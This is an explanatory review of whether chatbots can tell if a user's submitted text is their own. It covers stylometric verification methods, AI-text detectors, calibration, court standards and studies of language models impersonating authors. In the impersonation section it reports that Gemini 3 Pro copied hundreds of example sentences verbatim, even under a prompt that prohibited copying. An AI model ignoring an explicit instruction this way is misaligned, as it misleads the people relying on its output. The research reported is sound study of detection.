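# Can conversational AI detect when a user's contributions are not their own writing?

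## What is being asked, and what a chatbot can see

Authorship analysis tries to determine who wrote a text from its wording and any record of how it was written. For most of its history, it compared human writers, for example to decide which of two known writers had produced a disputed letter. Its main tool is stylometry, which measures writing habits such as the use of function words, punctuation and character sequences. Because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also produce text, analysts now also ask whether a person wrote it at all. Authorship also matters when a chatbot tutors or interviews someone, because the chatbot's usefulness can depend on whether the text it receives is the user's own.

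A student discussing a history assignment with a tutoring chatbot might write short, loose messages, mostly in lower case, such as a question about the deadline and "ok makes sense". The next message might then be 400 words in even paragraphs, with a thesis, two counter-arguments and no spelling mistakes. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers 900 conversations between 35 chatbots configured by educators and their intended users, mostly students, who wrote a median of nine words per message. The student's essay is about 44 times that length. But an essay differs from chat in length and in register (the variety of language a person uses for one kind of situation) whoever writes it, so the change alone is weak evidence of who wrote this one.

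The message raises three separate questions:

- *Did an AI write this?* AI-text detection tries to answer by comparing the wording with what language models produce. It needs no information about the student.
- *Did the same person write this as wrote the earlier messages?* This is authorship verification, which compares a questioned text with known writing, meaning text already accepted as the user's own.
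- *Did the student do the thinking?* This concerns the argument and the work behind it, and the wording is only indirect evidence.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. If an older sibling wrote the essay, no AI was involved, and the student neither wrote it nor thought it through. If the student worked out the argument in rough notes and had a model write it up, an AI wrote the words and the student did the thinking. If the student asked a model for an argument and retold it from memory, the student wrote the words but the argument came from the model.

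Teachers usually care most about the thinking, and good work is weak evidence of it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 students in a university course on mathematical proof were randomly assigned to get an AI chatbot and an AI feedback tool earlier or later in the term. While only the early group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the groups did not differ significantly. The early group may still have learned more, but a teacher judging by homework alone would have credited it with an advantage that the exam did not detect.

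### Prose and ideas

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, separate a text's *ideas*, which are what its author decided to say (claims, events, organization), from its *prose*, the words that say it. Either can come from a person or from an AI, which gives four combinations:

- **Human ideas, human prose.** The student argues the case and writes it down.
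- **AI ideas, human prose.** A model supplies the argument and the student puts it in their own words.
- **AI ideas, AI prose.** The student passes on the assignment and sends back what the model returns.
- **Human ideas, AI prose.** The student supplies the argument, or a full draft, and a model writes, rewrites or polishes it.

Some combinations are harder to recognize than others. Desai and colleagues gave 72 language models one document at a time and asked who wrote its prose and who came up with its ideas. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, labelled the prose correctly in every document with human prose and in 96.5% of documents with AI ideas and AI prose, but in only 81.2% of documents with human ideas and AI prose.

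This scheme distinguishes people from machines but doesn't distinguish the user from other people. It classifies the sibling's essay as human ideas and human prose, the same as an essay the student wrote. Adding "another person" as a possible source gives nine combinations instead of four, and only one of them is entirely the student's. Ideas also have to be distinguished from thinking. A student may take an argument from a model, test it, find a flaw and keep the rest. The ideas came largely from the AI, but the student did a fair amount of thinking.

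### What counts as the user's own writing

Common writing software can decide part of what appears on the page. In dictation, the speaker chooses every word, but the program may choose the commas, capitals and spellings, which are among the habits that stylometry counts. In machine translation, the writer chooses the content and much of the structure, but the program chooses all the words in the new language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on Kazakh text, found that one detector, meant to flag about 1% of human writing, flagged 7.9% of passages machine-translated from Russian and 7.7% of human passages polished by an AI. Whether it was right not to flag the other 92% or so depends on whether anyone wanted such text flagged, which the evaluation treats as a policy decision.

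Grammar correction raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Desai and colleagues count any human text that a language model has edited as AI prose, even if the edit was light. In the lightest version of one of their datasets, the median edit changed 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. A lightly corrected essay can therefore be AI prose by one definition and human by the other, even when everyone agrees on how it was edited.

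Human editors and ghostwriters also complicate the question. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from a professional academic editing service. Editing lowered a text's AI score on some detectors and raised it on others, although the shifts were large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13. A ghostwriter replaces the user's prose entirely, often by agreement, as when an official delivers a speech that a staff member wrote.

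Asking users whether a text is theirs may not settle who wrote it, because people can own a text in one sense but not another. In *TombWriter* (2026), a study of fiction writing with AI, several participants claimed ownership of the output but said it did not sound like them. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Draxler and colleagues that people claimed authorship of AI-assisted texts more readily than of texts another person had helped with. A user who sincerely says a text is theirs may therefore mean only that they directed the work.

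An essay the user wrote four years ago is entirely their own in prose, ideas and thinking, but it may match this week's messages poorly because writing habits change. Submitting it may also break a rule that requires new work, which is a different problem from submitting someone else's writing.

Users also share text they don't claim to have written. A quotation is someone else's wording that the user has chosen and, ideally, marked. A user might also paste in a landlord's letter and ask what it means. A verification test could correctly report that the letter and the chat have different authors, but the result would be useless because the user never claimed to have written the letter.

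What counts as a user's "own writing" depends on the setting. Before testing for it, one has to know what the user claimed as their own (the words, the ideas, or neither) and what help the setting allows. For example, a language exam may reasonably forbid grammar software that an employer would be glad to see a job applicant use.

### What the model receives

A chatbot's model works from its context, the text the service passes to it for each reply. The context normally holds the user's new message, the earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions from whoever set up the chatbot. It may also hold files. Of the 35 deployed chatbots in *EduWild*, 32 had at least one reference file attached, such as a syllabus, rubric or textbook, so a tutoring chatbot may well have the assignment in its context when the 400 words arrive.

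Chatbots differ in how much information about the user their context contains. Students reached the *EduWild* chatbots through anonymous links, without accounts, and their conversations had no user identifiers. By contrast, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working with the research organization Transluce, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, places the e-mail address of a logged-in user's account in the context. Memory files can add a name and a profession, and a model with access to the user's computer may find more in folder names, personal files or the settings of Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. These details help establish whose account it is, but not who wrote a given paragraph. Stored files can, however, include earlier writing to compare it with.

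Often the only known writing is the conversation itself, which is short. The median *EduWild* conversation with an end user had seven messages. Even if the student had sent all seven, at nine words each, they would total 63 words.

The model usually has no record of how a message was produced. According to *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026), a chat interface may record which text the user pasted, but the model usually receives the whole message as one block of plain text. The model also doesn't normally receive keystrokes, deletions or a view of the user's screen. *"Can You See Me Think?"* (2025) based a model's feedback on essays on how people had typed them, and relied on a purpose-built web page to log the keystrokes.

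Models also often fail to separate pasted text from the user's own words when nothing marks the boundary. Panthi and colleagues built 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a stray remark on the line below. All 20 models sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One model turned a comment about having barely slept into part of a revised technical question. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly lower the rate for any model, while explicit markers around the pasted text lowered it for 19 of the 20, including from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment is indirect evidence on authorship, because it measured where the remark ended up and not whether a model could locate the boundary if asked.

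At least one chat interface does mark pasted text for the model. By September 2026, Claude Code's chat box in the editor VS Code was marking any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks so that the model could tell it from typed text. A 400-word essay would exceed that limit, but the mark would look the same whether the student had copied the essay from another chatbot or written it in a word processor. Dictated text and messages that programs send directly to a model carry no paste record.

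### How often people paste

People routinely paste text into chatbots, so a paste is not suspicious in itself. In online surveys, where respondents have little reason to paste anything, paste records help researchers spot AI answers, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) relied heavily on them.

*Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025) analysed the prompts of 58 graduate students in a robotics course. In one lab session, the average prompt had 71 typed characters and 457 pasted ones, so about 87% of the text was pasted. In a later session, the averages were 64 and 280. These are estimates, because two teaching assistants judged by eye where each student's own words began and ended, and prompts varied widely in length, but even a large error would leave most of the text pasted.

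Much of what students paste comes from the assignment. *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2026) covers 16,851 student messages to a chatbot in a university AI course. Of these, 3,028 (18%) mainly supplied context such as assignment text, error messages or code. A language model assigned those labels and agreed only moderately with human coders, and some of the code may have been typed. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) found that students who handed the task to ChatGPT mostly pasted in the essay question and added little. Such pasting is some evidence of who did the thinking, but it is hardly a false claim of authorship, since the pasted words were the teacher's.

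Adults at work and at home behave similarly. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment on industrial decision tasks, 29 of 64 chatbot users pasted in parts of the task description. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average, with no significant difference in accuracy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that 10.6% of messages asked ChatGPT to edit or critique text the user provided, while another 4.5% asked for a translation. A United Nations University summary describes this as people asking for changes to "their own text". But the study classified messages by what they asked for, and one cannot tell who wrote an e-mail from a request to shorten it.

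### Two kinds of error and a base rate

Any test of authorship can go wrong in two directions. Suppose that 1,000 students each submit a long text as their own and that 100 of the texts are really someone else's or an AI's. A test then gives these results (the counts are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the student's own | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The student's own | 18 | 882 | 900 |
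| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine writing that the test wrongly flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of borrowed or AI writing that it misses, 10 of 100, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all the texts that are not the student's own, 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The share of flagged students who are innocent is different from the false-positive rate. In this table it is 18 of 108, or one in six, and it changes with the base rate even if the test stays the same.

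What counts as an error also depends on the question. If older siblings wrote 20 of the 100 borrowed texts, a perfect AI-text detector would correctly clear all 20, but anyone using it to check whether students wrote their own essays would miss those 20.

Error rates depend on the kind of text as well as on the test. Desai and colleagues report that one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, flagged the prose of one of 9,687 human-written texts, a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Those texts were in English and came from a collection whose documents averaged 751 words. The rate may be a fair guide to the student's essay, but it was not measured on nine-word messages like the ones that preceded the essay.

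## Comparing a text with the user's known writing

If the tutoring chatbot also has some of the student's earlier essays on file, an analyst could compare the new 400-word essay with them. This is called authorship verification, and forensic linguists, who study language as evidence, use it on documents such as threatening letters, wills and suicide notes. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes four murders after which the killer sent messages in the victim's name. In one, Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, on a world cruise and posed as her in e-mails to her family and friends for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but the linguists who examined the e-mails found that the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

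Starbuck had copied a habit that any careful reader could see. Verification depends mostly on habits that writers rarely notice, such as how often they use "but" or what they usually put after "so".

### The idea of an idiolect

Linguists call one person's version of a language an idiolect. In *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that no two people have identical grammars. In their account, people store word sequences they use often as ready-made units. One academic may write "it is known that" without thinking, while another writes "it is well established that". Because each person has heard and used a different mix of sequences, each ends up with a different stock of units. Nini and colleagues therefore compare grammar to gait or handwriting, which also come from habit and can help identify a person.

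The linguist Malcolm Coulthard, who has given evidence in several British cases, has called the "linguistic fingerprint" a misleading metaphor, because a fingerprint contains all the information needed for identification, whereas even a large sample of writing shows only part of a person's idiolect. In *Register Variation Explains Stylometric Authorship Analysis* (2023), Jack Grieve offers a different explanation of why stylometry works, arguing that authors are distinguishable because each writes in a slightly different register. He compared two newspaper columnists and found that the differences in how they used common words followed the same patterns as differences between registers.

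If Grieve is right, the student's move from chat to an essay changes what stylometry measures, whereas Nini and colleagues would expect some habits to survive the move. Nini and colleagues' experiments don't settle the dispute, because they compared e-mails with e-mails and reviews with reviews.

### Preparing the texts

The analyst first needs known writing that really is the student's. If the same ghostwriter wrote all the earlier essays, a new one by that ghostwriter will match them well. AI-polished essays cause a similar problem. The known writing should also resemble the questioned text in genre and date, and there should be enough of it. Nini and colleagues used an e-mail collection in which the known writing averaged 763 tokens (words and punctuation marks) per case and the questioned text 882. They removed headers, signatures, greetings and quotations, which show little about how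 someone composes a sentence.

Two texts can also look alike because they share a subject. Many methods count character n-grams, which are sequences of *n* characters. The four-character sequence "f th" occurs in "of the" and "if the", where it reflects grammar, but also in "grief therapy", where it reflects the topic. A program that counts such sequences may therefore attribute two texts about grief therapy to the same person when different people wrote them.

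Analysts reduce this risk by masking topic words. A program called POSNoise replaces most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, and keeps function words and punctuation. "The treaty weakened Germany, but it did not end the war" becomes roughly "the NOUN VERB NOUN, but it did not VERB the NOUN". This removes almost all information about the topic but keeps the way the writer joined the two clauses.

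### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows published one of the best-known measures of stylistic distance in 2002. It uses the most frequent words in a collection of texts, which are mostly function words. For each word, the analyst works out how far a text's rate lies above or below the collection's average, in standard deviations. This figure is the word's z-score. It prevents very common words such as "the" from dominating the result. Delta is the average difference between the z-scores of two texts, ignoring signs:

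Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here *n* is the number of words counted and zᵢ is the z-score of word *i*. Burrows used up to 150 words. The example below uses four, with invented rates per 1,000 words, to compare a questioned essay with known essays by the student and an older sibling. Z-scores are in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Questioned essay | Student | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
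| the | 50 | 10 | 62 (1.2) | 45 (−0.5) | 60 (1.0) |
| and | 28 | 5 | 24 (−0.8) | 33 (1.0) | 27 (−0.2) |
| I | 20 | 10 | 12 (−0.8) | 30 (1.0) | 10 (−1.0) |
| but | 6 | 2 | 7 (0.5) | 6 (0.0) | 5 (−0.5) |

The differences between the questioned essay and the student's writing are 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 0.5, so Delta is 5.8 ÷ 4 = 1.45. For the sibling's writing, they are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0, so Delta is 0.50, and the questioned essay is closer to the sibling's writing than to the student's.

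This evidence is weaker than it looks. Delta only ranks the candidates, so it would still put the sibling first if a friend had written the essay. The low rate of "I" may only mean that this assignment was less personal than the earlier ones. At 400 words, the essay would contain "but" about three times, so one more or one fewer would change its z-score by 1.25. To decide whether the student wrote the essay, the analyst also needs to know how much two texts by the same person usually differ.

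### The impostors method

Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter's impostors method (2014) approaches that problem by bringing in other writers. The analyst collects texts by people who certainly did not write the questioned text, and then repeats a comparison many times:

1. The program picks a random part of the features, such as half of the common four-character sequences.
2. Using only those features, it measures how similar the questioned text is to the known writing and to each impostor's text.
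3. It records whether the known writing came out as the most similar.

If the student's known essays are the closest match in 90 rounds out of 100, the match doesn't depend on a few features that happen to agree. If they are the closest in only 12, some impostor's writing usually fits better. The analyst sets the pass mark using cases where the answer is already known. Nini and colleagues report that Koppel and Winter got good results on texts as short as 500 words.

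The method's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of impostors. Oren Halvani found that it was 92% accurate on chat logs when the impostors' texts were also chat logs. Accuracy fell to 74% when the impostors' texts were blogs, and to 54%, barely better than chance, when they were business e-mails or academic articles. This is probably because chat logs resemble each other more than they resemble academic articles, whoever wrote them, so the known writing is the closest match in nearly every round.

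### LambdaG

LambdaG, the method that Nini and colleagues propose, compares probabilities instead of counting wins. After masking the topic words, a program builds a small statistical model of the author's grammar from the known writing. The model gives the probability of each token after up to nine preceding ones. The program then builds 100 reference models from other people's writing, each from the same number of sentences as the author's model. For every token in the questioned text it calculates

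λ(token) = (1/r) × Σⱼ log [P(token | preceding tokens; G_A) ÷ P(token | preceding tokens; Gⱼ)]

where G_A is the author's grammar model, Gⱼ is one of the reference models and *r* is their number. The score of the whole text, λ_G, is the sum over all its tokens.

If the author's model gives "that" a probability of 0.20 after "it is ADJECTIVE" and every reference model gives it 0.05, the token adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score. A token with a probability of 0.10 in the author's model and 0.20 in the others subtracts 0.69. A sequence that everyone uses, such as "of the", adds almost nothing even if the author uses it often. Because the score is a sum, the analyst can trace it back to particular sentences and highlight the words that contributed most.

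Nini and colleagues compared LambdaG with seven other methods on 12 collections of English texts. In each collection, the compared texts had the same author in half of the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. LambdaG ranked first in accuracy on seven collections and second on four. Its accuracy ranged from 95.5% on chat logs, where the questioned texts averaged 754 tokens, to 70.5% on news articles. Masking the topic words improved accuracy on all 12 collections, by between half a point and eight points.

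LambdaG fairly often mistook an author's own writing for someone else's. On e-mails, it rejected 6 of 48 texts that the author had written, a false-positive rate of 12.5%, and accepted 3 of 48 that someone else had written. On news articles, the false-positive rate was 35%. House style and editing may leave journalists less room for personal habits, and Nini and colleagues note that LambdaG also does worse on academic prose, where writers vary less. A student's formal essay may be closer to news articles and academic prose than to the chat logs.

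### Author embeddings

Neural methods learn their own features. LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a many-dimensional space. Training on many texts by many authors teaches the network to place texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. A program can then compare two new texts by measuring the cosine distance between their embeddings, which depends on the angle between them and is zero when they point the same way.

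Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, measured LUAR distances between Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The average distance was 0.197 between reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. The best threshold for telling the two apart was 0.265. A randomly drawn same-author pair was closer than a randomly drawn different-author pair about 96% of the time.

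It's harder to tell which features of a text LUAR relies on. Nini and colleagues adapted it to each of their collections twice, once with ordinary text and once with topic words masked. On news articles, masking cut its accuracy from 81.2% to 58.3%, which suggests that much of its success came from what each journalist wrote about. On question-and-answer posts chosen so that topic could not help, the masked version was more accurate, at 68.0% against 61.4%. Some of the drop on news may have occurred because LUAR was originally trained on ordinary text, which differs from masked text.

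### Measuring style with a language model's probabilities

A method from 2025 uses a general language model without training it on authorship at all. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, start by having a model rewrite both texts in a dry, neutral style. A second model then receives the neutral and original versions of the known text as an example, followed by the neutral version of the questioned text. The program reads off the probability that this model assigns to the questioned text's actual wording:

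score(Q | K) = log P(Q | neutral Q; K, neutral K)

Q is the questioned text and K is the known one. The model already has Q's content from the neutral version of Q, so the example from K can help mainly by showing how the author phrases things. If the example makes Q's wording much more likely, the two texts probably share a style.

Some wordings are easier to predict than others no matter who wrote them, so the raw score can't be compared across texts. Miralles-González and colleagues correct for this by scoring Q again with ten unrelated texts in place of K, and subtracting the best of those scores from the raw score. They then swap Q and K, repeat the procedure and average the two results.

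One test of the approach was an open-set task on fan fiction, in which a program must either name the right author from a list or recognize that none of the candidates wrote the text. The approach was right 74.7% of the time, against 59.4% for STAR, an author embedding similar to LUAR. In verification, it beat STAR on Reddit posts about a single subject, but STAR did better where topics helped to identify authors. The approach's weak point was that a pass mark set on one kind of text sometimes worked badly on another, especially on one of the fan-fiction collections. Accuracy mostly rose with model size, and the largest model tested had 24 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, so larger models may do better.

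### From a score to a likelihood ratio

A LambdaG score of 40 or a cosine distance of 0.3 doesn't say how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists prefer a likelihood ratio, which states how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. To get one, the analyst runs the method on many pairs of texts whose authorship is known and fits a curve, usually by logistic regression, that converts scores into ratios. For LambdaG the conversion has the form

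log LR = a + b × λ_G

with *a* and *b* estimated from the known pairs. This step is called calibration. A log ratio above zero favours the same author, one below zero favours different authors, and one near zero is inconclusive.

Analysts check the result with a measure called C_llr, which averages a penalty over both kinds of pair:

C_llr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs]

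A method that always returns a ratio of 1 gives no information and has a C_llr of 1. A perfect method scores 0, and anything above 1 is misleading on average. Nini and colleagues found that uncalibrated LambdaG scores, read directly as log ratios, had a C_llr above 1 on all 12 collections. The scores usually favoured the correct answer but greatly overstated the strength of the evidence. On scientific papers, calibration reduced C_llr from 18.0 to 0.89. LambdaG was 78% accurate on those papers, but a C_llr so close to 1 means that its calibrated ratios carried little information. On chat logs, the calibrated C_llr was much better, at 0.25.

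Suppose the student's essay gets a ratio of 20 in favour of another author, meaning that its features are 20 times more probable if someone else wrote it than if the student did. With a base rate of 10%, the odds before the test that someone else wrote it were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 20 gives 20 to 9, which is a probability of about 69%, not 95%.

The ratio also depends on who "someone else" is. The calibration pairs normally come from human writers, so the ratio compares the essay with other people's writing, not with the output of an AI imitating the student.

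### Can an AI imitate the user?

Zeng and Nini tested that alternative with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They used three collections of everyday writing: e-mails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text and chat messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people. For each collection, they took one text by someone who was not a target author and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each target author, given examples of that author's writing. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a one-sentence request to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them.

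Zeng and Nini then ran six verification methods on the results and calibrated every score into a log-likelihood ratio. Three methods were statistical: LambdaG, n-gram tracing (which here measured how many nine-character sequences two texts share) and a version of the impostors method. The other three were neural networks: LUAR, STAR and the older AdHominem.

Most ratios were negative, so the methods mostly rejected the imitations. Tweets were the easiest to reject and e-mails the hardest. AdHominem was the weakest method, with many ratios close to zero. The elaborate prompts did not reliably work better than the simple one. LambdaG and the impostors method wrongly accepted GPT-4o's imitations slightly more often than ordinary texts from other people.

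Some of the other methods were better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than at rejecting text by other people. On e-mails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for the imitations than for genuine e-mails by other people, and n-gram tracing's was 40% higher. Since no rejection rate can exceed 100%, LUAR rejected at most about 59% of the e-mails by other people, which is a poor result.

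Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and STAR were partly detecting AI text. They found that GPT-4o's imitations used more varied vocabulary and repeated themselves less than the target authors did. That would explain the result for n-gram tracing, which depends on people reusing their favourite phrases. For LUAR and STAR, which are neural networks, it remains a conjecture because nobody can tell which features they used. If it's correct, a rejection of the student's essay might mean that the student didn't write it or that no human did, and the score would not distinguish the two. A method that catches GPT-4o this reliably also may not catch an essay written by the student's older sibling.

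Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with six models newer than GPT-4o between December 2025 and January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one of them (about 2,100 words), and had it write a review of a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its LUAR distance from the originals was below the same-author threshold of 0.265.

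Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Gemini's success came largely from copying. With each of two prompts, one of which prohibited copying, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the examples. Two sets of reviews by the same human authors had only 58 such matches between them. A simple search for repeated sentences would have exposed many of Gemini's imitations.

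The distances also fit Zeng and Nini's suspicion. GPT-5.2 was given three of each target's reviews, but its imitations were still 0.449 away from their targets on average, as measured by LUAR. Reviews by two unrelated people were only 0.371 apart, so by this measure a stranger's reviews were typically closer to the target's than the model's imitations were. All six models have since been superseded, so their results may understate what current models can do.

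### Studies that find better imitation

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, found much higher figures for some kinds of writing. They gave six models a summary of a real text and five other samples by its author, and asked them to write a new text in the author's style. They then used a verification model, which they had trained on the same kind of writing, to judge whether the imitation and the original had the same author. They also ran four of the models without any samples. The table gives the average acceptance rates for those four.

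| Kind of writing | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 96% | 94% |
| E-mails | 96% | 85% |
| Reddit posts | 61% | 53% |
| Blogs | 19% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, the model had seen none of the person's writing and so couldn't imitate it, yet the verifier accepted 85% of its e-mails. Each imitation had the same content as the original it was compared with, and that was probably enough for the verifier to accept it in most cases. Giving the model samples of the person's writing raised the acceptance rate by 11 percentage points for e-mails and only two for news. The samples doubled the rate for blogs, but the verifier still rejected four out of five imitations.

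Jemama and Kumar (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, reported even closer imitation. They tested five open models on academic essays. The models passed as the author 91% to 100% of the time when given two paragraphs by that author, and 97% to 100% of the time when continuing an essay from its midpoint. They passed less than 7% of the time when given only a statistical profile of the author's style.

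Jemama and Kumar's verifier may have accepted text too easily. It was trained on the first and last 500 words of single essays, which share a subject as well as a writer, and half of its method was a general-purpose embedding that is sensitive to meaning. A model continuing an essay could therefore have passed partly by staying on the subject. Topic may not explain everything, because models that were given one sample paragraph and told to write about something else still passed 68% to 95% of the time. The verifier was also less reliable on human writing than its 97.5% accuracy on the original essays suggests. When they applied it to a more conversational collection of essays, it rejected 27% of the genuine same-author pairs.

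Many of the high acceptance rates come from experiments in which the imitation and the author's text had the same subject, although even then the verifiers did not accept most of the blog imitations. A new essay for a new assignment usually has a different subject from the earlier ones. When the subjects differed, the methods used by Zeng and Nini and by Gupta and Ishihara rejected most imitations, while Jemama and Kumar's verifier, which may be too lenient, accepted most of them. Ordinary AI output is therefore unlikely to pass as the student's own style under the stricter methods, at least with the models in these tests. However, Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which deliberate attacks on a verifier, made with open models, succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

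### Human ghostwriters

Comparison with known writing is one of the few tests of wording that can expose a human ghostwriter, since an AI-text detector should classify the ghostwriter's essay as human-written. Teachers call it contract cheating when a student pays someone else to do an assignment.

In the largest test of this kind, Stavngaard and colleagues trained a neural network on school essays from a company whose software most Danish high schools used, as reported in *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019). The network was right 87.5% of the time on an even mix of same-author and different-author cases. If its errors fell equally on both kinds of case, it would wrongly flag about 112 of 900 honest students. The "ghostwriters" were other students, so the test didn't include professionals who might try to write like a teenager.

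Off-the-shelf programs have given less consistent results. David Ison, in *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry* (2020), tested three of them on simulated cases and found average accuracies from 33% to 88.9%, depending on the program and settings. A school would have no obvious way to know which to trust.

In *Can Software Improve Marker Accuracy at Detecting Contract Cheating?*, Dawson, Sutherland-Smith and Ricksen (2020) bought assignments from cheating websites and tested whether experienced markers could detect them. The markers detected 48% unaided and 59% with a report from an early version of Turnitin's authorship software, which compares a submission with the student's previous work.

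### What courts have required

Courts have accepted authorship evidence in some cases and restricted it in others. In England, a jury convicted David Hodgson in 2008 of murdering Jenny Nicholl. The jury had heard Coulthard's comparison of text messages sent from her phone with her earlier messages and with Hodgson's. The linguistic evidence was one part of a larger case, and there were only two candidate writers. It is much harder to decide whether an essay was written by a student or by anyone else in the world.

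American federal judges apply the standard the Supreme Court set in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether a method is testable, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert witnesses has also expressly required the side offering the expert to show that the opinion more likely than not meets the requirements.

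In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey considered an FBI agent's comparison of threatening letters with a defendant's known writing. The judge let the agent point out similarities but did not let him tell the jury who had written the letters, because the technique had no known error rate and no recognized standards. The agent had relied on his own reading of the texts, whereas anyone can measure the error rate of a method such as LambdaG by running it on thousands of cases.

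In *R v T* (2010), a murder appeal that depended partly on a shoe mark, the English Court of Appeal objected to an expert's use of numerical likelihood ratios because the figures for how common each shoe was were too uncertain. It accepted such ratios for DNA, where the statistics are more reliable. Many forensic scientists criticized the ruling, but the need for good population data applies to language too. A ratio for the student's essay would require reference essays by comparable students on comparable assignments, and error rates from e-mails or product reviews could not replace them.

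## Testing whether a text was written by AI

AI-text detection doesn't require writing known to be the student's, so it can be tried on the 400-word essay even if the tutoring chatbot has only a few short messages from the student besides it. Most purpose-built detectors either use a language model to calculate how predictable the words are, or use a neural network trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. People also ask general chatbots whether a text is AI-written, but those weren't designed for detection.

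### How predictable the words are

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually outputs one of the more probable ones. AI text therefore tends to be predictable to language models in general, whereas people more often use words that a model gives a low probability.

Perplexity measures this. Detectors usually work with its logarithm, which is the average improbability of the tokens:

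log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens)

Here *L* is the number of tokens. The table applies the formula to two versions of a short sentence. The probabilities are invented, and the figures in brackets are their negative natural logarithms.

| Token | "The war ended in 1918" | "The war fizzled in 1918" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 (1.61) | 0.20 (1.61) |
| war | 0.02 (3.91) | 0.02 (3.91) |
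| ended / fizzled | 0.10 (2.30) | 0.0002 (8.52) |
| in | 0.50 (0.69) | 0.20 (1.61) |
| 1918 | 0.25 (1.39) | 0.25 (1.39) |
| Sum | 9.90 | 17.04 |
| log PPL (sum ÷ 5) | 1.98 | 3.41 |

The perplexities are e^1.98, or about 7, and e^3.41, or about 30. The model's average uncertainty in the first sentence was equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 on the log scale would classify the first sentence as AI and the second as human. One unusual verb accounts for the entire difference here, but a single word matters much less in an essay of several hundred tokens.

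Perplexity alone can mistake human writing for AI writing, and AI writing for human writing. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that it fails on human documents that were in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. The model can predict such a document almost word for word, which makes it look AI-generated.

The opposite error occurs when a user asks for something odd. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara astrophysicist. The detector doesn't have the request, and without it the combination of words is improbable whoever wrote it. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI text.

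Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. At each position, the program takes all of one model's predictions for the next token and works out how improbable they are, on average, according to the other model. The result is the cross-perplexity, which estimates how unpredictable a machine's own choices would be at that point. The score is a ratio:

B = log PPL ÷ log X-PPL

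If both sentences in the table had a log cross-perplexity of 2.5, their scores would be 0.79 and 1.36. Binoculars classifies anything below 0.901 as AI. The capybara passage scored 0.73, because its strange subject had raised both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. On news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of texts written by the version of ChatGPT available at the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

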